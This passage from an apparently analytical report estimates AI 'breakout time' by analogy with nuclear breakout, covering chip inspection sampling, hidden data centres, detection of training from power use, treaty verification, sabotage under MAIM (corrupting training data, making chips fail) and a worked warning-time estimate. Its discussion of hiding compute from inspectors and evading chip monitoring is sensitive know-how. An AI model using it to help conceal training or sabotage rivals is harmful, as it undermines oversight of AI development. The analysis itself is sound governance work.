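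Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that defenders might not adapt in time if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. A sudden improvement in analysing existing satellite and sonar data would be especially dangerous, because the rival would see nothing being built. Even then, they expect testing, new doctrine and political decisions to slow the attacker down. If progress is gradual, their view is better supported than Pimpale's, because the attack Pimpale describes has to succeed completely and would fail if even one submarine survived.

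The estimates for the three end points differ as much in quality as in length.

| End point | Slowest step | Published range | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a rival with cyber operations | Getting into enough defended networks and staying there until the attack | None known | Good on models' skills in simulations, very thin on attacks against a defended state |
| Conventional superiority | Producing the weapons and training forces to use them | None known for the whole process; Pimpale gives at least 1–2 years for satellites and 5–7 for submarines | Real programmes to learn from, but most began before AI could do much of the design |
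| Removing a rival's second strike | Building missile defence, if the attacker needs it | 2–5 years from a sufficient AI lead (Pimpale); his figures for the parts suggest 3–5 | One analyst's judgement, which other specialists dispute and nobody can test |

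## Where the comparison with fissile material fails

Anyone with a calculator can check Heinonen's estimate that Iran would need nine months to break out. Nobody can check Pimpale's two to five years in the same way. The nuclear calculation works because six things are at least roughly true of nuclear weapons:

1. A bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can measure.
2. Analysts know how much of that material a bomb needs.
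3. Physics fixes the work it takes to produce that amount.
4. Making weapons material looks different from making reactor fuel.
5. A state either has a working bomb or does not, whatever weapons other states have.
6. Inspectors have access to the plants.

An AI breakout time calculated in the same way would need a counterpart to each of the six, but none has an exact one. Some mismatches make the estimate more uncertain, so the analyst has to publish a wider range. Others bias it in a known direction, which the analyst can correct. A mismatch can also make the estimate meaningless, because the number of months is undefined until someone adds an assumption.

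### Counting chips instead of weighing uranium

Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied, so a thief can take them and leave the original in place. An engineer can also carry a better training method abroad in her head. An inventory of models would therefore reveal little about who has them.

The usual reply is that inspectors could count chips, because a state needs them to train a model or to run many copies of a stolen one. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are separate objects that can each carry a serial number, while inspectors can measure nuclear material only with some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors measure it to within 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error.

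Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to chips. States would report the location and serial number of every advanced AI chip. Inspectors would choose numbers at random, and the data centre's staff would have to produce those chips. If m chips out of N are missing and inspectors check n of them, then:

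chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − m ÷ N)ⁿ

The table applies this to 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the world total that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes from Epoch AI. It assumes that inspectors want a 90% chance of detection, which is roughly the IAEA's target for significant diversions of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

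| Missing chips | Chips to check for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 16 | 2.9 million |

Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year, so catching the loss of 1,000 chips would take less work than the agency already does. Catching the loss of 16 H100-equivalents, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site, would take about 20 times the IAEA's present effort.

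Random checks cannot reveal chips that no state ever reported, and there may be many of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities Epoch has located hold only about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. By contrast, when the IAEA lost access, it had a figure for Iran's 60% enriched uranium to the nearest 100 grams.

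Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but think satellites might miss smaller ones. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a 10-megawatt site would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need four years to match the computing used to train Grok 4. Whether small hidden sites matter therefore depends on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model.

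Hiding a bigger site is possible but difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, because large training runs currently need constant hands-on repairs. Intelligence agencies could also watch the ships that lay power cables and the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels. A data center in a disused mine with its own power supply would be much easier to maintain, and a government could pass off the construction as mining.

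Inspectors of AI would also lack one of the best tools for finding secret nuclear sites. Enrichment scatters tiny particles of uranium, which inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. If an operator moves the chips out of a data centre before an inspection, there may be nothing left to show which model it trained there.

The supply of new chips is easier to watch than the supply of uranium. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could track every new chip from the factory and, in the worst case, stop production. Inspectors would then have to find only the chips hidden before an agreement began.

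Chips are a good enough substitute for uranium to allow an estimate of warning time. The number of chips a state has is very uncertain, but it cannot exceed total sales. Uncounted copies of models also bias the estimate, which will be too long if it ignores theft.

### No agreed amount

The IAEA's figure of 25 kg is a convention, but physics keeps it close to the amount a bomb needs. An analyst estimating the compute needed to train a dangerous military model could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Huawei's Horinger campus, with its 81,000 H100-equivalents, would take less than four days to do a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about a year to do one of 10²⁷. If a dangerous model needs an amount between those two, the campus's breakout time is somewhere between a few days and a year.

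A treaty could set a FLOP limit by convention, as MIRI's does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors proved a developer had stayed below the limit, governments would still need a separate analysis of whether the limit prevented the harm they feared. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison with nuclear treaties, whose inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. AI researchers have no such test for whether a system will do harm, and their methods for looking inside neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

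The amount of computing needed for a military capability becomes clearer once somebody has achieved it. If an American model can design a sensor that tracks submarines, the computing used to train that model is an upper limit on what a follower needs, provided the follower knows the same methods. The follower's breakout time is then uncertain by perhaps a factor of a few. The leader's breakout time is much more uncertain because nobody has done what it is attempting. Current methods may not be able to do it with any amount of computing, so an estimate for the leader should include some chance that it never succeeds.

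### Work that keeps shrinking

Iran's IR-2m centrifuges did about four times as much work a year as its IR-1s, but a bomb still took 5,360 SWU, so an analyst had to update only the machines' output. With AI, an analyst must also update the requirement, because chips get faster while better methods reduce the computing needed for a given model. MIRI cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year.

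A state with few chips can therefore finish sooner by starting later. If it waits for better methods before training, its total time in years is:

total time = wait + (training time with today's methods ÷ 3^wait)

The total time, including the wait, is shortest when the state waits until the training run would take 1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months. A state that could already finish faster than that should start at once. The table shows the result for a model that would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods.

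| H100-equivalents | Time if training starts now | Shortest total time if methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.4 years |
| 16 | 2,500 years | 8.1 years |

The last row depends on more than seven years of steady improvement, which can't be counted on. An agreement that restricted research into training methods would also slow the decline. The state also has to learn the new methods from published work, its own researchers or spies. Still, an estimate based on today's methods will be too long, and the error will be by far the largest for small, hidden projects.

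The analyst can correct this bias by assuming a rate of improvement, publishing results for a faster and a slower rate, and recalculating often. A single discovery could still make the estimate wrong overnight, while the amount of separative work needed for a bomb cannot change so suddenly.

### Telling military work from civilian work

When Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, every government could see that this was far above the level used in reactor fuel. AI has no comparable level, because a developer can use the same chips, engineers and often the same model to write commercial software or to plan an air campaign.

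The nuclear signal is weaker than it looks, though, because civilian and military equipment overlap, a problem Baker says nuclear and AI inspectors share. A state that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb, and the signal comes only if it enriches the uranium further.

Inspectors could at least tell whether a data centre is training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for detecting training from five-minute stretches of a site's power use. The method works against most attempts at concealment, and those that weaken it make the training slower or less effective. It gives a false alarm in 1% of stretches, and it flags stretches from even the best-hidden runs several times as often.

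If a hidden run sets off the alarm in 3% of the 288 five-minute stretches in a day, it would produce about nine alarms, while an innocent site would produce about three. After a week, the totals would be about 60 and 20, a difference far too large to be chance if the stretches are independent. A week is short compared with a training run that lasts months. But power readings can't show whether the run is training a better tutor or a better system for hunting submarines.

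To learn what a developer is training, inspectors would need to know the code and data it uses. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to get this information without handing over the model: security features inside the chips that record what they do, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. They expect that a determined state could get around both until researchers solve several technical problems.

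Even perfect monitoring of large training runs might miss the step that produces a dangerous capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that other states would have little early warning if that step took only a small amount of further training on an existing model. Those states might have to wait for evidence from outside the data centre, such as sensor trials at sea or a new drone factory.

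All of this delays detection but does not change how long the breakout takes. An analyst who assumed that rivals would notice an AI breakout as quickly as inspectors notice high enrichment would therefore overestimate the warning time.

### A finish line that moves

Iran's first bomb would need the same amount of uranium whether Israel had no nuclear weapons or a thousand. Decisive military power is different, because it is a lead over somebody. If the attacker and its rival both improve steadily, the time the attacker needs is:

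time = (required lead − present lead) ÷ (attacker's monthly progress − rival's monthly progress)

Suppose the attacker has a lead of 12 units, needs 60, and gains six a month.

| Rival's monthly progress | Time to a decisive lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months |
| 4 | 24 months |
| 5 | 48 months |
| 6 or more | Never |

The attacker has the same resources in every row, but its breakout time also depends on what the rival does. Breakout time here means the time the attacker needs to gain a given lead over that rival.

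Arguably, the nuclear end point isn't completely fixed either. A single crude device too big for a missile gives a state much less than a tested arsenal does, and the number of weapons it needs depends on its enemies' defences. Some AI end points are fixed, such as a capability that a treaty forbids. And if the breakout is secret, the rival won't react to it, so an analyst can assume that the rival will keep progressing at its present rate.

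These replies work only if the analyst states the assumption, since a breakout time for decisive military power is meaningless unless it specifies how the rival responds. An estimate that does so is meaningful but still very uncertain, because small changes in the rival's progress matter a great deal when the two sides are closely matched.

Rivals may also fail to notice when a state has finished. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior US officials refused to believe the test had happened. The first superintelligent model will release no such particles. According to the same article, decisive leads in the contest between hiding weapons and finding them are likely to be short and hard to judge at the time. An attacker could gain a decisive lead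 without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it had one.

### What inspectors could do

No international body has access to AI data centres comparable to the IAEA's access to nuclear plants. The IAEA gained that access over time. Baker traces how its inspections expanded from research reactors to every declared nuclear facility in most countries, and how the strongest nuclear inspection systems all replaced weaker ones.

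The standard inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA little ability to find secret sites. Baker reports several explanations from experts, often offered with little evidence. Negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find such sites and report them, an assumption that Iraq's secret programme proved wrong. They may also have thought most countries incapable of building a complete fuel cycle in secret, or believed that governments would never accept wider searches.

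Proposals for international AI agreements may be repeating the mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such plans and found that the plans focus most on preventing violations on monitored chips and less on finding chips outside the system. They also expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models require less computing power.

Baker is cautiously optimistic that AI inspection could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if researchers develop secure ways to check chips and governments start early with a limited system that they can expand. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, though any undiscovered violations would be missing from that record. His cost estimates also assume that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. If better methods reduce that to a few hundred chips, the comparison with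 nuclear inspection becomes much less encouraging.

States can accept inspections and still keep secrets. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Under an earlier treaty, each stationed 30 monitors outside a missile factory in the other's territory to check what came out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests similar joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and estimates that states could have it ready in under two years.

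States can also watch each other without inspectors. The first treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles relied largely on satellites. Seismic and other sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But a trained model is harder to recognise from far away than a missile silo or an explosion. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying, all of which governments could start soon. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

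Without inspection, an estimate of AI breakout time could be too long or too short, because analysts don't know what the state is starting with or how long detection would take. Any estimate for Iran since June 2025 is uncertain for the same reasons. Better access would reduce both uncertainties, but analysts still wouldn't know how much computing the military model needs.

### Why MIRI prefers a wartime coalition

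MIRI's broader objection applies to nonproliferation as a whole, which tries to keep a technology that some states already have from spreading to others. *The Coalition* (2025), by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, proposes to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence in the first place. It would restrict the research as well as the final training run, so that a violator would have to keep years of work secret.

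Breakout time works as a measure for a country trying to reach a capability that another country already has, but it works poorly for the country in the lead. When Iran's breakout time was a year, the bomb was 70 years old and every difficult step had already worked somewhere else. A state at the frontier of AI is closer to the position of the United States in 1942, when nobody could have calculated a reliable date for the first bomb.

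The MIRI Technical Governance Team's alternative is a defensive military coalition, in which rivals join forces against an urgent common threat. For example, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany. The team argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some powerful actors would expect to gain so much from superintelligence that no threat would stop them. The coalition would therefore have to make superintelligence impossible to build. The team argues elsewhere that not every country would have to join, as long as the members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

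The comparison with the Second World War explains why rivals might accept large costs to stop superintelligence. At its peak, the war cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, though MIRI's team expects stopping superintelligence to cost much less. The comparison is less useful for judging whether rivals would agree that there is a threat. The Allies could see the German army, but the team concedes that the danger from superintelligence is less clear and not external in the same way. A government that thinks it can control the technology may see it as a prize instead. MIRI also wants a worldwide halt, so it has a stake in a comparison that makes one look achievable.

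A coalition would shorten the response time in the warning-time inequality, since allies who had already agreed on the danger and the response would need less time to decide. It would not measure how long a breakout would take. The team would still borrow many tools from nonproliferation, including export controls and chip monitoring.

### Mobilisation and naval races

Once a state has a capable model, industrial mobilisation is a better comparison than enrichment. A government preparing for a long war needs to know how many weapons its factories will produce each month and how quickly that number can grow, much more than it needs to know when the first weapon will be finished.

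Suppose two countries each complete their thousandth drone a year after ordering an AI breakout. One then builds 100 a month and the other 5,000. If the end point is 1,000 drones, both have a breakout time of one year. Six months later, the first has 1,600 drones and the second has 31,000. A mobilisation estimate would show this difference because it gives output over time, but it wouldn't show whether 31,000 drones were enough to win.

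Naval building races are a better model for measuring decisive power than fissile material, because each side's strength mattered only in comparison with the other's. Before the First World War, an analyst could forecast how many battleships Britain and Germany would have in each of the next few years, because ships took years to build in yards that outsiders could watch. An AI version would compare, for each year, the attacker's expected ability to track submarines with the number of submarines the defender could keep hidden.

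The naval record also shows how such forecasts go wrong. When Britain launched the much more powerful *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made older battleships obsolete, including its own large fleet, and gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start. A new training method could similarly reduce a country's lead in AI. In 1909 British leaders ordered eight more battleships because they feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, but the German surge never came.

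Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleship fleets to a ratio of about 5:5:3 and scrapped existing ships. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the treaty as a precedent for dismantling data centres and chip factories to lengthen breakout times. The comparison works well for hardware but poorly for models, because a rival's model can be copied quickly and a rival's fleet could not.

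The spread of electricity suggests a slower process than either. The Modern War Institute article cites Jeffrey Ding, who studies how new technologies affect the balance of power, for the view that such general-purpose technologies take years or decades to spread. Like Danzig, Ding stresses a country's ability to absorb them. An analyst who accepted this would measure how many military units use AI well and expect the leader's advantage to grow gradually.

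The naval comparison is the best of these for a second-strike end point, because the analyst has to forecast the defender as well as the attacker, and Pimpale and his critics disagree mostly about the defender. Breakout time is still the better measure for the narrower question of how soon a follower with a known number of chips could train a model that matches one a rival already has.

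## A worked estimate of AI warning time, and how it could mislead

Even a rough estimate of AI warning time has to specify the starting conditions, the end point and the rival's response. In this example, the state attempting the breakout leads the world in AI. Its models can already automate machine-learning engineering, its companies run large data centres at home, and it has ordinary modern factories. Its nuclear-armed rival keeps improving its own AI and defences at the present pace until it detects the breakout. The rival would then respond to a cyber threat by repairing and isolating its networks, to a conventional build-up by making more weapons, and to a threat to its second-strike capability by dispersing and hiding its nuclear forces.

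### Inputs and totals

The table gives a low and a high value in months for each stage of the breakout and each part of the rival's reaction.

| Months | Cyber | Conventional | Second strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise compute | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | Low values assumed; high values partly sourced (Epoch AI) |
| Reach the capability | 0–6 | 3–12 | 9–18 | Second strike sourced (forecasts cited by Gan); others assumed |
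| Develop military uses | 1–6 | 6–24 | 12–24 | Second strike partly sourced (Pimpale); others assumed |
| Field them at scale | 3–24 | 12–36 | 18–48 | Second strike partly sourced (Pimpale); others assumed |
| Detection | 1–12 | 3–12 | 3–18 | Assumed |
| Decision | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | Assumed |
| Response | 2–6 | 12–24 | 3–12 | Assumed |

Only nine of the 42 values rest partly on a published figure. The six months for mobilising compute are Epoch AI's five months for equipping finished halls, plus one month for taking control of them. The time to reach the second-strike capability is nine to 18 months. These are the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, which Gan cites, of the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Pimpale's two to five years for a disarming strike cover the last two stages together, and the split between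 them is a guess.

If the stages ran in sequence, breakout time would be their sum. A simple way to allow for overlap is to assume that each stage starts when the one before it is half finished:

breakout time with overlap = ½ × (mobilise + reach + develop) + field

Pimpale's estimate already allows for parallel work, so the values for the last two second-strike stages come to 24 and 60 months under this rule. The rival's margin is:

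margin = breakout time − detection − decision − response

| End point | Breakout time, in sequence | Margin, in sequence | Breakout time, with overlap | Warning time, with overlap | Margin, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 5 to 42 | −17 to 38 | 4 to 33 | −8 to 32 | −18 to 29 |
| Conventional | 22 to 78 | −18 to 62 | 17 to 57 | 5 to 54 | −23 to 41 |
| Second strike | 40 to 96 | 6 to 89 | 29 to 72 | 11 to 69 | −5 to 65 |

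The low end of each margin combines the fastest breakout with the slowest detection, decision and response, and the high end does the opposite. Neither end is likely, because every input would have to be at its extreme at the same time.

Warning time falls below zero only for the cyber end point, where a four-month breakout could finish eight months before the rival noticed it. For conventional war the rival always gets some warning, but in the worst case it has five months and needs 28 to decide and build weapons. For the second strike, the rival is five months short in the worst case if the stages overlap. An analyst who added up the stages as if they ran one after another would find a six-month surplus and tell the rival it was safe.

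### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows by how many months the margin changes, with overlap, when one input moves across its whole range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Cyber | Conventional | Second strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise compute | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reach the capability | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Develop military uses | 2.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Field them at scale | 21 | 24 | 30 |
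| Detection | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Response | 4 | 12 | 9 |

Fielding matters most for all three end points. Compute and model capability, the two inputs that AI specialists know most about, together change the result by seven months at most.

That ranking depends on the ranges, though. Gan also reports 90th-percentile forecasts of 3.6 to 15.5 years for the same stretch of AI progress. At 15.5 years, reaching the second-strike capability would outweigh all the other inputs combined. The AI stages look unimportant here because the table uses median forecasts and starts with a state that already leads.

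A worried government can do more about detection than about any other input, and detection also affects which other inputs matter. If the rival noticed nothing until the state began fielding weapons, and then took three months to be sure, it would have 15 to 45 months' warning of a second-strike breakout, however long the earlier stages had taken. Better estimates of model progress would not change that figure. For a cyber breakout, fielding means getting into networks unnoticed, so the rival could miss this stage too.

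A fixed detection time is also a simplification, because intelligence services find things partly by luck. Gan treats findings as arriving at random at a steady average rate, which gives:

chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−breakout time ÷ average detection time)

With an average detection time of six months, the rival would have only a 49% chance of catching a four-month cyber breakout before it finished, and a more than 99% chance of catching a 33-month one. Over a 12-month window, a 90% chance of detection requires six times as much monitoring as the 32% chance that was enough to make cheating unprofitable in Gan's example.

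### How much warning is enough

In 1989, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear forces, a US government group assessed how to verify it. According to Gan, the assessment distinguished between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures. Collection takes up detection time, judging significance is part of decision time, and countermeasures take up response time. Governments are poorly prepared to judge significance for AI.

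They had a good answer for START. *Verifying START*, from the Arms Control Association, argued that both countries would keep such large retaliatory forces that only large-scale cheating would matter militarily, and that such cheating would be easy to detect. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, which reviewed the treaty after the Soviet Union broke up, noted that the military's Joint Staff had repeatedly reached a similar conclusion. Intelligence agencies could not count everything, but the Joint Staff thought the resulting risk mattered little militarily.

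With AI, the significance of a violation depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Gan shows how much this matters for two countries with equal compute and capability that have both paused. If one secretly resumes, it is ahead at once, so the other has time to respond only if a small lead is harmless. Let Δ be the lead that would be decisive, in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause, and d the number of months since the pause began. The time to respond is:

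response window = ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)] ÷ γ

Here γ is the growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 a month, which doubles capacity every year. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. If a six-month lead is decisive, the window is 6.0, 3.3 and 1.7 months at the same points. Two governments with the same intelligence could therefore differ by a factor of two on how long they have. In Gan's example, an agreement between equals could last until month 12.4 if the decisive lead is 12 months, but could not start if the decisive lead is six months.

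Each possible response also needs a different amount of warning. Gan models one response, in which a government that has paused could restart its own programme. If restarting is immediate, his main agreement is worth keeping until month 18.9. If restarting takes one month, the agreement is worth keeping only until month 14.8, and if it takes two months, only until month 10.9.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In Gan's main example, restarting recovers half of a prize worth 4, with a 60% chance that the renewed race ends without catastrophe, so its expected value is 1.2. Subtracting 0.6 for development and 0.2 for added risk still leaves a gain, so the government would restart. But Gan's scenario gives a race an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, the expected value falls to 0.4, less than the development cost alone, and the government would rather keep waiting. The threat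 becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause. Before then, no amount of warning would help a government that relied on restarting.

Hardening defences can take months or years, depending on the method. The worked estimate allows three to 12 months to disperse and hide nuclear forces. If the rival instead had to build a new class of submarine, which Pimpale puts at five to seven years at best, the margin would run from −77 to 8 months. A breakout that leaves ample time to deploy decoys could therefore still leave too little to build submarines.

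Sanctions would do little against the state in this example because it already has the chips for the first two stages, though a ban on imported parts might slow its factories. If a country still had to buy its chips, sanctions imposed before delivery could add years.

Sabotage has an earlier deadline than the other responses. A government that wants to ruin the training of the model behind a second-strike breakout has to act before the model is ready. Developing the model takes 9.5 to 21 months with overlap, while the full breakout takes 29 to 72 months. If detection took 18 months and the decision another four, sabotage would start at 22 months, too late even in the slow case.

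### When a short estimate encourages an attack

Pruet and colleagues use two countries to describe the incentives. One leads in AI and can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. The second country does better by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but if they arrive abruptly, waiting may leave it worse off than a war would.

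A simple calculation shows where warning time comes in. The trailing country gains from attacking if:

s × q × (1 − r) × L > C

Let s be the chance that the attack works, q the chance that the leader would otherwise get a decisive advantage, and r the chance that the trailing country can still respond in time if it waits. L is the loss the trailing country would suffer from the leader's advantage, and C is the loss it would suffer from attacking, including from retaliation. Suppose L is 100, C is 20 and s is 50%. In a gradual case where q is 10%, attacking reduces the expected loss from the leader's advantage by at most 5, which is less than C, so the country waits. In an abrupt case where q is 60% and the country would have no time to respond later, the reduction is 30, which is more than C, so it attacks. If the country thinks r is 50% in the abrupt case, the reduction falls to 15 and it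 waits.

Because an estimate of warning time directly affects r, a short estimate can make an attack look worthwhile even when nothing about the leader's AI has changed.

The abrupt case does not require a sudden jump in computing. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military plan, such as a change to supply lines, that looks attractive but fails many decisions later. If it fails after ten decisions, a commander whose AI reliably looks eight ahead will miss the flaw, while one whose AI looks 12 ahead can lead an opponent into choosing the plan. Planning depth may grow smoothly from seven to 12, but the advantage appears suddenly when it passes ten. The paper also describes an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cyber operations. With such AI, a country could have years of warning for one end point and almost none for another.

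*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the abrupt case, in which an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person is copied 10,000 times. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival would have reason to fear such a project because the state running it might lose control of the AI, or might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.

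Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any such bid, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Its escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come next, followed by physical strikes on the same targets and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because attacking a data centre is much easier than protecting one.

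A state might try to protect its data centres from attack by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. But the longer construction time would only delay a state by a few years, and Gan, citing *Against racing to AGI*, argues that technical advances can make deterrence temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept that MAIM needs upkeep, and suggest agreements against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

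Under MAIM, a rival is supposed to sabotage the project if its threat fails, which partly answers the MIRI team's objection that no threat would stop some leaders. This works only if the rival can find the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could spy on most AI companies using only a flaw in iPhones or the office messaging program Slack that the maker hasn't discovered. A secret government project would probably be harder to spy on, especially if it needed only a small data centre.

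Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that the victim may mistake it for a fault, because training runs are unpredictable. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that blames its own engineers has not learned that its rival is willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which may require attacks that the victim recognises.

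MAIM is therefore most convincing for a huge training run at a known site, and much less convincing for a modest project that starts from a stolen model. Even for the large run, MAIM makes errors in the estimate more dangerous. A state can expect an attack if any rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk, and a published breakout time of a few months could create that belief. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that rivals could tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities.

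The 2025 attacks on Iran show that restraint may not protect a state with a short breakout time. The breakout estimate may not have caused the attacks, though, since Israel and the United States had other reasons to fear Iran.

### When a long estimate breeds complacency

If a government is told it has six years of warning, it may put off decoys and network repairs that would take six months. The danger is greater if the estimate assumes that science will advance at its historical rate. Pruet and colleagues call this assumption the "seemingly conservative" side of the uncertainty, and warn that relying on it becomes riskier if AI speeds up military research.

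Estimates also go out of date without any visible change. For example, catch-up time shrinks if compute keeps growing during a pause. In Gan's main case, a government that still quoted the original figure after two years would think it had twice as much time as it did.

A state considering a breakout can also read the estimate. If a rival publishes a detection time of 18 months, it reveals how long a secret project might go unnoticed. Pruet and colleagues note that a better understanding of an opponent can encourage adventurism by making victory look achievable. This risk is a reason to keep the detection time secret, but then the public cannot check the warning time that politicians quote.

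### Three ways to report it

A single number is easy to remember but also easy to misuse. The middle values in the worked estimate give 12 months of warning for a cyber breakout, about 30 for a conventional one and 40 for the second strike, which average to 27 months. An official who saw only the average would not know that a cyber breakout could finish before anyone noticed it, or that the second-strike figure rests largely on one analyst's judgement. Iran's breakout time was also a single number, but it measured the time to one well-defined end point, whereas this average combines three.

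Giving a separate range for each end point avoids mixing them and shows how uncertain the estimates are. For the second strike, the range would be 11 to 69 months of warning. An official who wants an attack can quote the low end of such a wide range, and one who wants to save money can quote the high end. Analysts can make this harder by stating the assumptions behind each end and the response they are considering. For example, "11 to 69 months" is much easier to quote selectively than "If detection takes 18 months, we would have 11 months of warning, which is too short to disperse our forces if the decision takes four months and the work takes 12."

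Catch-up time is a relative measure, so analysts can avoid the hardest inputs, which are what decisive power is and how long factories take. Negotiators of a pause could recalculate it every few months and shorten the inspectors' deadlines as it fell. But it does not show whether a follower that caught up could do anything with its new position. It is also no use for a country already in the lead. Between equals it is zero from the first day, so every pause would look hopeless even if a small lead did no harm.

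For a treaty that pauses AI development, catch-up time is the better figure to report as long as one side is clearly behind. Defence planners need the ranges, because their decisions depend on which weapons are coming and how long their own response takes. Either estimate should include the date it was made and an expiry date.
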